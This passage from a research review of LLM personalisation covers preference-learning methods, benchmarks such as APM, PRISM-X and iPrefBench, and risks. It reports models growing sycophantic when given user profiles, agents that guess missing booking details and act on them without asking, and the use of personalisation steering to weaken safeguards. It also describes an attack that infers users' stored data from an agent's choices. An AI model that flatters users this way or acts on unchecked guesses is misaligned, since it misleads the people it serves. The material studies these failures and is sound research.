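|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Choices | Nothing | A weight for each named attribute |
| CIPHER | Edits | Nothing | A written description for each past task |
| Variational preference learning | Choices | Encoder and reward model | A short list of numbers, read off by the encoder |
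| LoRe | Choices | Base rewards | Weights that are never negative and sum to one |
| PReF | Choices, from selected questions | Base rewards | Weights of either sign |
| Variational reward factorization | Choices | Base rewards, their curves and the encoder | A bell curve, converted into weights |
| T-POP | Choices, from selected questions | Nothing | A small reward network |

### Do tastes stay fixed, add up and show in behaviour?

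These methods rest on three assumptions. The first is that a preference stays the same long enough to be worth learning. Drift adds up a user's choices, counting one from last year as much as one from today. For example, if a user made 50 choices in favour of concise answers and then changed their mind, it would take 50 equally strong choices the other way to bring the weight back to zero. Giving older choices less influence would speed this up but make the estimate noisier. Preferences also vary with the task, as the results for summaries showed. CIPHER handles this by drawing only on similar tasks, whereas Drift applies the same weights to every request.

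Another assumption is that a user's taste is a weighted sum of separate qualities. Such a sum can't represent a preference for some of a quality but not too much. If one joke improves an answer, the sum predicts that five jokes will improve it five times as much. Bose and colleagues describe an alternative called PAL, which gives each user an ideal point and judges answers by their distance from it, so an answer can have too much of a quality as well as too little.

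Learned base rewards partly solve the problem. A neural network computes them from both the prompt and the answer, so a single reward could favour brevity in emails and detail in code. But it learns to do this only if the people in the training data differed in that way. Drift depends more on its list of attributes. Its predictions got worse when Kim and colleagues replaced the list with five qualities for which carefully labelled data exists, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The five scores were probably more accurate, but they left out too much of what people cared about.

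The last assumption is that behaviour reveals preferences at all. One PRISM user said they used language models only to learn languages. Drift gave this user a high score for concise answers and low scores for old-fashioned English, exclamations and proverbs. Kim and colleagues point out that the low-scoring features could all get in a learner's way. This explanation is reasonable, but it came after the result, and one could have explained a high score for proverbs by saying that learners enjoy idioms. A better check would be to show people their inferred weights and ask whether these match their preferences. The weights can also reveal more than a person meant to disclose.

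### When to ask and when to infer

Even with a good estimate of a user's preference, a system must decide whether to act on it. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies this decision. In its example, a user first says that they prefer savoury food, which establishes the preference. They later mention exploring local bakeries, which makes the preference uncertain, and eventually say that they have come to enjoy something sweet, which revises it.

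The researchers showed people 500 dialogues in five languages and asked which of several replies they preferred. Each reply followed a different strategy.

| Strategy | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the known preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Ask for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Check whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
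| Offer options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Switch to the new preference | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

People clearly did not want the assistant to act on a preference it was unsure about, but they had no favourite among the alternatives. Offering two kinds of snack was almost as popular as asking which kind the user wanted. The participants were judging single replies in other people's conversations, so they might have been more patient with such questions than someone who has to answer them all day.

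Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, then wrote their own replies to similar dialogues. They used a suitable strategy 83% of the time when the preference was established, but only 37% of the time when it was uncertain and 48% when it had been revised. Their most common mistake was to keep following the old preference. Yet when the same models chose from a list of four replies, they picked a suitable one more than 80% of the time in all three situations, compared with 50% for guessing.

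Whether a system should ask the user or act on its guess depends on how likely the guess is to be right, how bad a wrong guess would be, and how much a question would bother the user. As a worked example, suppose a correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, and a question always leads to the right answer but subtracts 0.2 for the user's time and annoyance. Acting on a guess that is right with probability p is worth 2p − 1 on average, and asking is worth 0.8, so the system should ask whenever p is below 90%. If a wrong guess is worth −5, as it might be in a letter to an employer, the system should ask whenever p is below 97%. If a wrong guess is again worth −1 but a question subtracts 1, the system should ask only when p is below 50%. Applying this rule requires a reliable estimate of p. Drift's fixed-length weights do not provide one, since they look the same after two contradictory choices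 as after a hundred consistent ones.

Prompting did little to improve the models' decisions. Dey and colleagues tried explaining the strategies, giving examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning and supplying an accurate history of the user's preferences. The history had almost no effect. Explanations and examples made the models more cautious in general, so they did better with uncertain preferences but worse with established ones. Training four open models helped more. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of suitable strategies from 48.0% to 55.5%, and adding a reward for matching the model's internal representation of its strategy to people's choices raised it to 65.5%.

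Training changes the served model, but another result from Dey and colleagues suggests a way to avoid this. When they told the models which strategy to use, the models used it 95% of the time. A separate program could therefore judge how reliable a preference is, choose whether to act on it, ask the user or offer options, and put that single instruction in the prompt. How well such a program would choose is still unknown, because Dey and colleagues supplied the correct strategy themselves.

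## Testing whether a method personalises

A method can estimate a user's preferences accurately and still write answers that suit the user no better than ordinary ones. An improvement counts as a personalisation gain only if the user prefers their personalised answer both to a good answer meant for everyone and to the answer the same method would write for somebody else.

### Two comparisons

Let s(u, v) be user u's score for the answer that a method personalised for user v, and s(u, 0) the same user's score for the best shared answer. The two gains are

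gain over the shared answer = average of s(u, u) − s(u, 0) over all users

gain over another user's answer = average of s(u, u) − s(u, v) over all pairs of different users

In the worked example below, Ana likes short answers and Ben likes detailed ones.

| | Shared answer | Ana's answer | Ben's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1, Ana's scores | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Method 1, Ben's scores | 5 | 7 | 7 |
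| Method 2, Ana's scores | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Method 2, Ben's scores | 5 | 4 | 7 |

Both methods score 2 points higher than the shared answer. But under method 1, Ana and Ben would do equally well with each other's answers, so the method has improved the answers in general without personalising them. Under method 2, a user's own answer scores 3 points higher than the other user's answer.

The second comparison cancels out differences in general quality, because every personalised answer counts equally often as somebody's own and as somebody else's. An answer that is better written therefore gains no advantage on average. The result of the first comparison, however, depends on how good the shared answer is. Most of the tests described so far used the served model's ordinary answer, which a method can beat by being better for everyone.

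### Measures that can miss the gain

A reward model is the least expensive judge, but it is a poor one if it also steered the answers. The main result for ARGS, for example, came from the same reward model that had guided the text. Suppose a personal reward model's scores are pure noise. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers still raises the average score by 1.8 standard deviations, but the user gains nothing (worked example).

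Language models used as judges can give high personalisation scores to answers that only seem personalised. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, told Qwen-3.5-27B to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about any user. The judge's average personalisation score rose from 1.90 to 8.89 out of 10, while its average score for overall quality fell from 8.06 to 6.46. Giving the judge a description of a user to check the answers against reduced the effect but did not remove it. With a list of traits, the personalisation score rose from 4.87 to 5.48.

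Other measures compare an answer with text the user wrote or edited. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), people rated summaries for a given audience and then edited them. The ratings correlated at only 0.37 with a standard measure of how similar in meaning the original and edited summaries were.

The same study compared real users with simulated ones, using a simplified version of the editing test that Gao and colleagues designed for CIPHER. The system summarised Wikipedia articles, and the user edited each summary for an assigned audience, such as young children watching television. The system tried to learn from these edits either by putting past edits in the prompt or by keeping a running list of preferences. With GPT-4o as the user, both methods beat a system without learning after a single edit. With 30 people, putting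 past edits in the prompt brought no significant improvement between the first summary and the last. The method that kept a list of preferences did improve, but the people in that group mostly just deleted sentences, and Gröner and Chiou do not trust the result.

The human groups had only 8 to 13 members each, after 46 of the 76 recruits dropped out or were excluded, so the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It showed more clearly that people and GPT-4o edit differently. For the children's audience, GPT-4o's edited summaries averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's. GPT-4o also rewrote more heavily and more consistently, which made its preferences easier to learn. CIPHER's own main test used GPT-4 as the user, so it may have exaggerated the benefit in the same way.

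### Preferences that no stereotype predicts

A model can also appear to personalise by relying on stereotypes, for instance by assuming that enthusiastic people want enthusiastic answers. Spohn and colleagues designed the Arbitrary Preference Mappings benchmark (APM), published in May 2026, to remove this shortcut along with the judge's bias. It describes simulated users by ten traits of their writing, such as enthusiasm, and answers by ten qualities, such as persuasiveness. A random table C decides which trait goes with which quality, and in which direction. In one run, enthusiastic users want persuasive answers, and in another they may want answers that avoid persuasion. The preferences of user u are

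p = C · a

where a lists the user's traits, with 1 for a trait, −1 for its opposite and 0 for neither. A judge rates the answer on each quality separately, and the score is

p₁ · (rating on quality 1) + p₂ · (rating on quality 2) + …

Spohn and colleagues proved that a method which ignores the user has an expected score of zero, however biased the judge is. If the judge gives every answer 8 out of 10 for persuasiveness, for example, the random table C is as likely to multiply the 8 by 1 as by −1, so the average is zero. The proof assumes only that the entries of C average zero and do not depend on the users, prompts or answers. If users are also as likely to show a trait as its opposite, an answer written for a randomly chosen other user has an expected score of zero too. A positive score then implies a gain in both comparisons (worked example).

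The methods were trained on 4,000 simulated users' scores for sample answers, then tested on 1,000 new users with two earlier prompts each. Routing trains a small classifier to predict which quality matters most to the user, and adds an instruction such as "be persuasive" to the prompt. Retrieval finds the three most similar training users and adds examples or summaries of what they liked to the prompt. A third method learns to turn the user's history into an artificial token placed before the prompt, and also tunes the served model. The table gives the number of users for whom the personalised answer beat the ordinary one, divided by the number for whom it lost, averaged over ten random tables.

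| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Retrieval, examples | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Retrieval, summaries | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Learned token | 1.00 | – |
| Routing | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Told the user's strongest preference | 1.64 | 2.88 |

A ratio of 1.79 means routing won 64% of the comparisons that were not ties (worked example). The ratio rose to 2.21 with four earlier prompts instead of two, and fell to 1.23 with only 500 training users. Routing leaves the served model unchanged and needs one small classifier for all users, so these results support the methods in this family. But even a model given the user's strongest preference won only 74% of the time, partly because short factual questions leave little room for style.

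The same judge scored the final answers and supplied the scores from which the methods learned. The random table cancels a general bias in the judge, but not an error such as scoring emphatic writing as persuasive. If the judge makes that error, a method can learn to write emphatically and get full credit. APM also gives no credit for sensible guesses about what users prefer. People who write tersely may well prefer terse answers, and a method that assumes this could please many real users but score zero on APM.

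### Preferences that need an indirect inference

*VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, September 2026) rewards the kind of generalisation that APM rules out. In its cases, a user's profile does predict a preference, but the link comes from findings in psychology rather than similar wording. In one task, the model reads a user's past conversations about work and hobbies, infers the user's personality, and comforts the user after a distressing event with a coping strategy that research associates with that personality. In the other, it infers the user's occupation and judges whether the user's leisure interests are of the type that usually goes with that occupation.

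The benchmark has 3,504 invented people and 12,239 generated conversations. Human reviewers checked and corrected the 128 test cases. The table shows averages over six models. The fine-tuned models were a different set and were generally smaller.

| | Right coping strategy | Word overlap with a reference answer (BLEU) | Job and interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 21.5% | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Full history in the prompt | 18.4% | 3.03 | 60.8% |
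| Summary of the history in the prompt | 24.2% | 3.35 | 62.2% |
| Retrieved extracts, matched by meaning | 22.7% | 3.11 | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuning on other users | 18.0% | 9.11 | 84.0% |

Fine-tuning tripled the word overlap, but the fine-tuned models chose the right strategy less often than models that had no information about the user. They had learned what a comforting answer looks like but not which one to give. A test that measured only word overlap would have shown a large gain. The differences between the prompting methods are less certain, since one model's score on 128 cases has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points (worked example).

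The main difficulty is connecting a personality trait to a preferred strategy. Two fine-tuned models were right every time when the history stated the preferred strategy, but 57% and 68% of the time when it stated the trait instead and they had only to make that connection.

The correct answers come from average tendencies across many people, and no user ever said which strategy helped. Jiang and colleagues warn that such tendencies are weak evidence about an individual and should not override what a person says they want.

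### How much do real preferences differ?

Personalisation can only help if people prefer different answers. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, looked for such differences using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. For each of 115 active users, they ranked 20 models by that user's votes alone and compared that ranking with the overall one. When they used the Bradley-Terry formula, the average correlation was 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. They conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for most people.

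But each ranking is based on very little data. Users needed only 25 votes to qualify, and the average user had submitted 59 different prompts. If each prompt led to one vote, each model appeared about six times for the average user, and only two or three times for the least active. A model that wins 60% of its contests in the long run has a 46% chance of winning no more than three out of six (worked example). Rankings this noisy would correlate poorly with the overall ranking even if everybody had the same taste.

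Results from the study's other ranking method also suggest noise. Elo ratings, which change by a limited amount after each contest, gave an average correlation of 0.43 on the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry formula is more sensitive to individual taste. It is also more sensitive to chance when a model has only a few votes. The study does not report ranking the models separately from each half of a user's votes, which would help to tell taste from noise because a ranking that reflects taste should be similar in both halves.

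Some of the real variation may also reflect what people ask. A programmer and a novelist may rank models differently because the models differ in how well they code and write fiction. A single model that handles both tasks would serve them equally well without information about either user.

PRISM, the dataset behind several tests in the previous section, has better information about each person. In late 2023, its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, said what they wanted from a language model and then rated answers from up to four models to each opening prompt. But PRISM has few conversations per person, typically six, which is a weakness for testing personalisation. The models were also told to keep answers under 50 words, which limits how much the answers can differ in style.

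In October 2026, Chen, Zheng and Zhu used PRISM in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* to predict which of two answers a person would rate higher in a held-out conversation. Information about the person, including stated priorities and earlier ratings, raised accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people like in general raised it by 1.11 points. People still differed consistently in how much they valued several features, above all length, but six conversations were too few to estimate those differences well.

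The same analysis shows that part of the apparent gap between what people say and what they choose comes from crude measurements. People who said that a quality such as creativity mattered to them gave higher ratings to models that other people had found strong on that quality, but not to answers that scored well on a simple text measure of it. Concrete requests were also useful, since people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones.

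### Tests on the people concerned

The most direct test of individual tuning is Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. They invited 530 of the PRISM participants back about two years later to talk to four models without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B model;
- the same model tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings;
- the same model tuned on everyone's ratings together with a short set of learned numbers for each person;
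- a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters, given the person's demographic details in the prompt and, for some participants, a summary of their preferences.

Unlike most methods in this family, tuning changes the weights, but comparing the two tuned models still shows whether a gain is personal or general. The table shows how often participants chose each model's first answer and how they rated whole conversations, from 0 to 100, relative to the ordinary model.

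| | First choice | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Personal information in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from tuning on pooled ratings. Individual tuning added 1.5 points to the rating, which was small but statistically significant, and the difference in participants' final rankings was not significant. If the study had compared individual tuning only with the ordinary model, personalisation would have appeared to add nearly 6 points. Kirk and colleagues did not show anyone the answers tuned for another participant, so the study lacks the second comparison.

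Prompting did poorly largely because its answers were short. Its first answers averaged 262 characters, against 306 for the ordinary model and 355 for the tuned ones, and each additional 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57. After adjustment for length, prompting's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant. The prompts contained profiles assembled by the researchers, so the test doesn't show how well a short instruction typed by the user would have worked.

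Participants also said which model seemed most personalised to them. In 79% of trials they chose the model they liked best, and they ranked the ordinary model, which had no information about them, as more personalised than the model with their details in its prompt. Asking people whether an answer feels personal therefore seems to measure mainly how much they like it.

Kirk and colleagues then used GPT-4o to simulate each participant. Given the real conversations, it ranked the four models, and its overall results correlated at 0.99 with the human ones. But it ranked the pooled model above the individually tuned one, whereas the human results had the opposite order, and this is the only comparison that measures personalisation. GPT-4o identified a participant's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People's own rankings and ratings agreed on a favourite only 69% of the time,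 so even a perfect simulation should not be expected to reach 100%.

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for an AI research assistant. The system infers a profile from papers that a researcher selects, proposes ways to adapt a report, and then writes the report. Language-model judges preferred the personalised proposals to generic ones 91% to 95% of the time. In a pilot with an early version, five people liked the two kinds of proposal about equally, although all five preferred the personalised reports.

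In the main study, 21 computer scientists used the system for up to 90 minutes each and were satisfied with 73% of its outputs. They saw no generic version for comparison, so this figure does not show whether personalisation improved the outputs. From the interviews, Balepur and colleagues identified nine common errors that their automatic measures had missed, such as overstating how widely a trait applied to someone's work, or narrowing a question too much to fit a profile. They then asked four language models to predict which outputs the users had disliked, but none did better than always giving the most common answer.

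Studies with real end users are rare. The same team examined 31 personalisation papers from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference in the field, and found that only two included such studies.

### Agents that guess instead of asking

When a model acts for a user, a wrong guess can lead to a wrong booking, not just an unsuitable sentence. In October 2026, *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues) tested agents with 130 incomplete requests on a simulated phone. For example, when the user asks for a table at "my usual restaurant" tomorrow, the agent can find the restaurant in the user's history of 3,051 events but has to ask about the time and the number of guests. Where possible, the researchers made the correct value differ from the app's default, so an agent could rarely succeed by accepting it.

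Claude Opus 5, the best of seven agents, carried out 91.6% of the required actions, such as making a reservation, but completed only 47.7% of the tasks entirely as the user wanted. It made the right choice 76% of the time when the history contained the answer and 51% of the time when it had to ask. It asked for 44% of the details it could not have known, while the other agents asked for 11% to 26%.

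Some agents noticed that a detail was missing and guessed it. Others didn't notice, including one that booked a round trip on the dates the app had filled in. When Claude Sonnet 5 was told, in an extra step, to settle ambiguities before acting, it asked for 85% of the necessary details, up from 26%, and its success rate rose from 39% to 54%. But the share of its questions that were necessary fell from 60% to 43%.

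More history also had mixed effects. Giving Qwen3.8-27B the 50 most relevant events raised its accuracy from 35% to 63% on choices that the history could settle. But with the full history, it asked for only 21% of the details it needed to request, compared with 34% with no history. Having more information about a user seems to make an agent less likely to identify what is still missing.

Ning and colleagues' benchmark uses one invented person and a simulated user who answers questions, so it cannot show whether an agent would treat two people differently. Its strength is that most choices have a definite right answer, so scores depend less on the judge's taste. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 96% of the individual criteria.

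### What a convincing test would need

A convincing test would use people whose data was not used to develop the method. It would compare the method with a plain prompt in which each person states what they want, giving both the same amount of computation. Each person would then judge answers from both, along with some that the method had personalised for somebody else, without knowing which were which.

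| Test | New users | Plain-prompt baseline | Judged by the user concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM-X | No, the tuned models had learned from their earlier ratings | A profile, not the user's own instruction | Yes |
| APM | Yes, simulated | Only with the true preference supplied | No |
| VIBE-Bench | Yes, simulated | History or a summary, not a stated wish | No |
| Research assistant | Yes | No | Yes |
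| Editing summaries | Yes | No | Yes, but for an assigned audience |

None of these five tests gave the methods it compared equal computation or showed people answers personalised for someone else. The tests of individual methods have similar gaps. MATO's comparison included plain prompting but gave it less computation, and Drift's tests of whole answers relied on invented personas.

Adding an answer personalised for another user would require only one more answer per prompt, but detecting a small gain takes many judgements. If people prefer their own personalised answer to another user's 55% of the time, a test needs about 780 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference (worked example). Judgements from the same person are not fully independent, so a few dozen participants would be enough only to detect a much larger effect.

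## Risks to users and limits on personalisation

A personalised answer can be exactly what a user prefers and still be bad for that user or someone else. Asking users which answer they prefer cannot detect this, because it measures what they want now. That can differ from what they would endorse after thinking it over, and from what they and the provider owe to other people.

### When these standards conflict

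A user's request can show what they want now without showing what they will endorse later. For example, a novelist might ask for praise and no criticism of a half-finished draft. A year later, she may wish the model had pointed out the flaw in the plot, or she may be glad of the encouragement because it helped her finish.

Suppose a man tells a model about a quarrel with his flatmate and wants to hear that he was right. If the model encourages him, the flatmate will have to live with the result, though she cannot give her side. But the model has only his account, which may be accurate.

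A third person has thought carefully about politics and, on reflection, wants explanations from only one point of view. Her choice alone harms nobody, but if millions of people make the same choice, public debate may lose the shared facts it depends on.

Most personalisation methods follow the first standard, because they rely on choices, edits and instructions, which record what someone wanted at one moment. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) therefore do not assume that users would endorse the outcome on reflection. Stated preferences can be stable, though. In the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues showed participants the preferences they had written down two years earlier, and 92% agreed that these still applied.

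### User control and fixed limits

The 2024 paper argues for wide user control partly because a few developers and typically fewer than 100 paid raters now set the defaults for hundreds of millions of people. When WebGPT, an early OpenAI system, was asked what a wedding looks like, its answer favoured Western customs. Users who can adjust the model do not have to wait for a provider to notice their dialect, disability or culture, and they gain a sense of ownership over the technology.

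This argument is strongest when users know what suits them and bear the consequences of their choices themselves. When either condition fails, there is a case for fixed limits. Hateful text, for example, has consequences for other people. A system that keeps following a user's past choices can also narrow later ones, so the user's preferences become partly a product of the system. The paper also lists dependency, profiling and loss of privacy as risks.

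Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of control. The law forbids some content, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each provider sets its own limits on contested content. Users decide the rest, such as reading level and style. No lower tier can override a higher one.

The middle tier is the least settled. One provider might allow "anti-woke" jokes while another permits only centrist political positions, and the paper accepts profit as one possible basis for the decision. Users can then leave a careful provider as easily as an overly strict one.

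The tiers also protect other people better than they protect a user's own long-term interests, because a flattering or one-sided answer may break no rule about content. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), which presents an earlier version of the framework, let providers impose requirements as well as restrictions. Requirements suit this problem better, because a ban on content cannot make a model mention an option it would otherwise leave out.

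Later work has questioned how much personalisation is desirable and how much harm it does. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, argue that the right amount depends on the task, since a tone that comforts someone in distress may be out of place in a factual answer. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, found no effect on many of the outcomes they measured, and conclude that researchers should test supposed harms before building policies on them.

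### Irrelevant details and missing options

Wang and colleagues tested personalisation through prompts and memory. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered questions with no personal context, with a profile, with retrieved conversations, and with both. The profiles covered ten attributes, such as age, health and preferences. The table averages the published scores across the models (worked example). Higher scores mean less of the unwanted effect.

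| | No context | Profile | Memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal details | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Useful options mentioned | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Resisting the user's opinions | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

Profiles harmed performance more than memories did on all three measures, but results varied widely between models. With a profile, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97 for avoiding irrelevant details and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11.

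The first and third rows probably exaggerate the harm. In the first row, a model that has no personal details cannot mention them, so it automatically scores 100. In the third, a judge measured how far an answer moved from a general one towards the user's preferences, and some of that change may have been welcome.

The second row is more informative. The researchers pooled the models' answers to 100 requests for advice, which gave about 20 options per request, and marked the ones that would be useful to each of 50 invented people. Personalised answers left out more than half of the useful options. The omissions depended on attributes such as gender, age and physical health, in ways that reinforced stereotypes. Users cannot see what is missing, although a short list of the best options can still be better advice than a long one.

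Profiles also lowered accuracy on standard test questions by up to 4.3%, even though the correct answers did not depend on who was asking. The models sometimes turned factual answers into unrequested personal guidance. Wang and colleagues call this "advice inflation", but they identified it by reading examples and do not report how common it was.

One remedy was to have the model consider, before answering, whether it needed the personal context. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details from 16 to 91. But the five models tested still mentioned only 36% to 53% of the useful options, compared with 71% to 87% when they had no personal context. The extra step seems to reduce mentions of a profile more than it reduces the profile's influence on the answer.

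### Agreeing too readily

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with a user. *OP-Bench* (2026) distinguishes three forms in systems with memory: accepting a false fact, confirming a past conversation that never happened, and always taking the user's side in a moral dispute. Agreement is a fault only if the user's claim is unjustified, so a test has to establish that first.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, labelled the claims in 3,298 messages from invented users and sent them to 14 models. Placing the user's profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile had little effect, so the presence of a profile alone did not explain the increase. When 32,000 tokens of maths, science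 and coding came between the profile and the message, the increase shrank to 2.4 points.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations from 38 students, who each sent a chatbot an average of 90 queries over two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The table shows how often the models did not suggest the writer was at fault, and how many percentage points each kind of context added to that rate.

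| | No context | Conversation history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise, which may explain much of their effect. Llama 4 Scout also became 15 points more agreeable after conversations that had nothing to do with the user, so a long context can have an effect by itself. The largest increases in this study far exceed the 7-point average in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, but the two studies used different models and different kinds of claim.

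In PRISM-X, which changed the model's weights, the two versions tuned on people's ratings scored 0.50 points higher than the untuned ones for sycophancy on a 10-point scale, and 0.63 points higher for behaving like a friend. One of the two had no information about individuals, so these increases are mainly an effect of training on ratings. After adjustment for length and other traits, each extra point of sycophancy raised a conversation's rating by 2.25 points out of 100. People rewarded sycophancy in the moment, though they might not endorse it later.

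None of these experiments adjusted token probabilities, but the arithmetic suggests that doing so could make the problem worse. As a worked example, suppose a profile raises the probability that an answer opens by agreeing with a false claim from 20% to 27%, about the average increase that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured. Setting Context Steering's λ to 3, which amplifies the difference between predictions made with and without the profile, would raise that probability to 54%.

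Best-of-N carries a similar risk, as in the earlier example of flattering answers, because strong selection can magnify a weak bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) likewise treats the number of candidates as a form of optimisation pressure. The human comparisons used to train reward models seem to be only weakly biased towards agreement. In three datasets, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the agreement was often appropriate.

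### Five days with a personalised model

Studying single answers reveals little about how personalisation affects people over time. In September 2026, Akbulut and colleagues reported a trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in their prompts. One had no personal information, another received summaries of earlier sessions, and the third received a summary of a detailed questionnaire.

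Participants felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful and competent as the days went on, but this happened equally in all three groups. Personalisation also had no significant effect on how much people regretted sharing information or how many of the chatbot's impossible suggestions they accepted. The study was designed to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones.

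With the memory version, the number of personal details people disclosed grew faster from day to day, although they did not describe their conversations as more intimate. They also accepted more plausible suggestions than the group without personalisation. Both results come from exploratory analyses and need confirmation.

After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less willing to follow the chatbot's advice. The memory version had no earlier sessions to draw on, so the instruction to personalise may have been the cause.

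By the end of the trial, people who had used the memory version or the version without personalisation were less comfortable asking other people for advice. The questionnaire group showed no decline. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model drawing on a questionnaire feels more like a machine, so it replaces human advisers less easily. This explanation is speculative. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it is unclear how much of the decline the chatbot caused.

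### What a user model exposes

A system that stores conclusions about a user instead of the original conversations can still leak those conclusions through the choices they influence, as Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*. Their attacker is an outsider, such as a supplier, who deals with someone's agent but has no access to the account. If the agent picks vegetarian restaurants when nobody has mentioned diet, and later picks vegetarian catering, the outsider can infer that the user is probably vegetarian.

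The researchers scored such inferences from 0 to 1, combining how many were correct with how much of the stored information they covered. With up to 16 follow-up requests, their method scored 0.62, compared with 0.10 for the best earlier attack. On memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, it averaged 0.50 against 0.18 with only three requests, although this test covered just 20 stored facts per service. In one analysis, more than a third of the inferences were wrong, so an outsider could also act on false beliefs about someone. Defences that altered individual responses left substantial leakage. Stronger controls that tracked earlier requests reduced it further but made the agent less useful.

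How a system stores preferences affects how easily users can inspect and correct them. If preferences are stored as a written list, a user can find "vegetarian" and change it to "vegetarian on weekdays" or delete it. PRISM-X's individually tuned model represented each person as a learned mixture of shared vectors, which is as hard for that person to interpret as PReF's weights. To correct such a vector, a user has to supply new choices, which may not move it in the right direction. To remove one fact, someone would have to find every choice that reflected it and fit the vector again.

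Anyone can read a stolen list, but a stolen vector is of little use without the model that interprets it. However, a vector offers no obvious protection against an outsider who watches the agent's choices. Li and colleagues designed their attack to work however the system stores its information, although their main tests used systems that stored memories or graphs of facts, not learned vectors. A readable list may also omit information that the system uses. Users could check for this by deleting an entry and seeing whether the answers change.

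People seem to prefer taking an active part in personalisation. On average, PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of methods based on explicit choices or statements at 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences without asking. Inference also introduces the errors described earlier, which users can correct only if they can see what was inferred.

### Enforcing a limit at run time

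The same arithmetic that adds a behaviour can weaken one, so people can misuse these methods to undermine safeguards. A provider therefore has to apply its limits outside the settings that users control, which it can do only while it runs the model itself. People who download the weights control the whole computation, so only legal limits still apply to them.

One option is to reserve a share s of the total weight for safety and let the user divide the rest. This works only if the provider also caps the other rewards, because without a cap, no share below 100% guarantees that a safe answer will outscore an unsafe one. Suppose, for example, that the unsafe answer scores 3 points lower on safety, and the cap prevents any two answers from differing by more than 4 points on the user's objectives. The safe answer is then certain to have the higher total if 3s is greater than 4(1 − s), which requires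 s to be above 57%.

The provider can also limit the total strength of steering. If the combined rewards of any two answers differ by at most R, steering multiplies the odds between them by at most exp(R/β). If the served model gives a kind of answer once in a million times, steering could raise that to at most about once in 6,700 times when R/β is 5, or once in 45 when it is 10 (worked example). The limit has to apply to the whole answer, not just to each token, because a bonus of 0.1 per token can add up to 10 over 100 tokens.

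A minimum safety score does not depend on how much the user values other objectives. If the minimum applies to the average across answers, as it does in worst-case objectives, some answers can still be dangerous. For example, if safe answers score 1 and dangerous ones score 0, a required average of 0.95 allows one dangerous answer in 20. Applying the minimum to every answer avoids this, but it relies on an accurate safety model.

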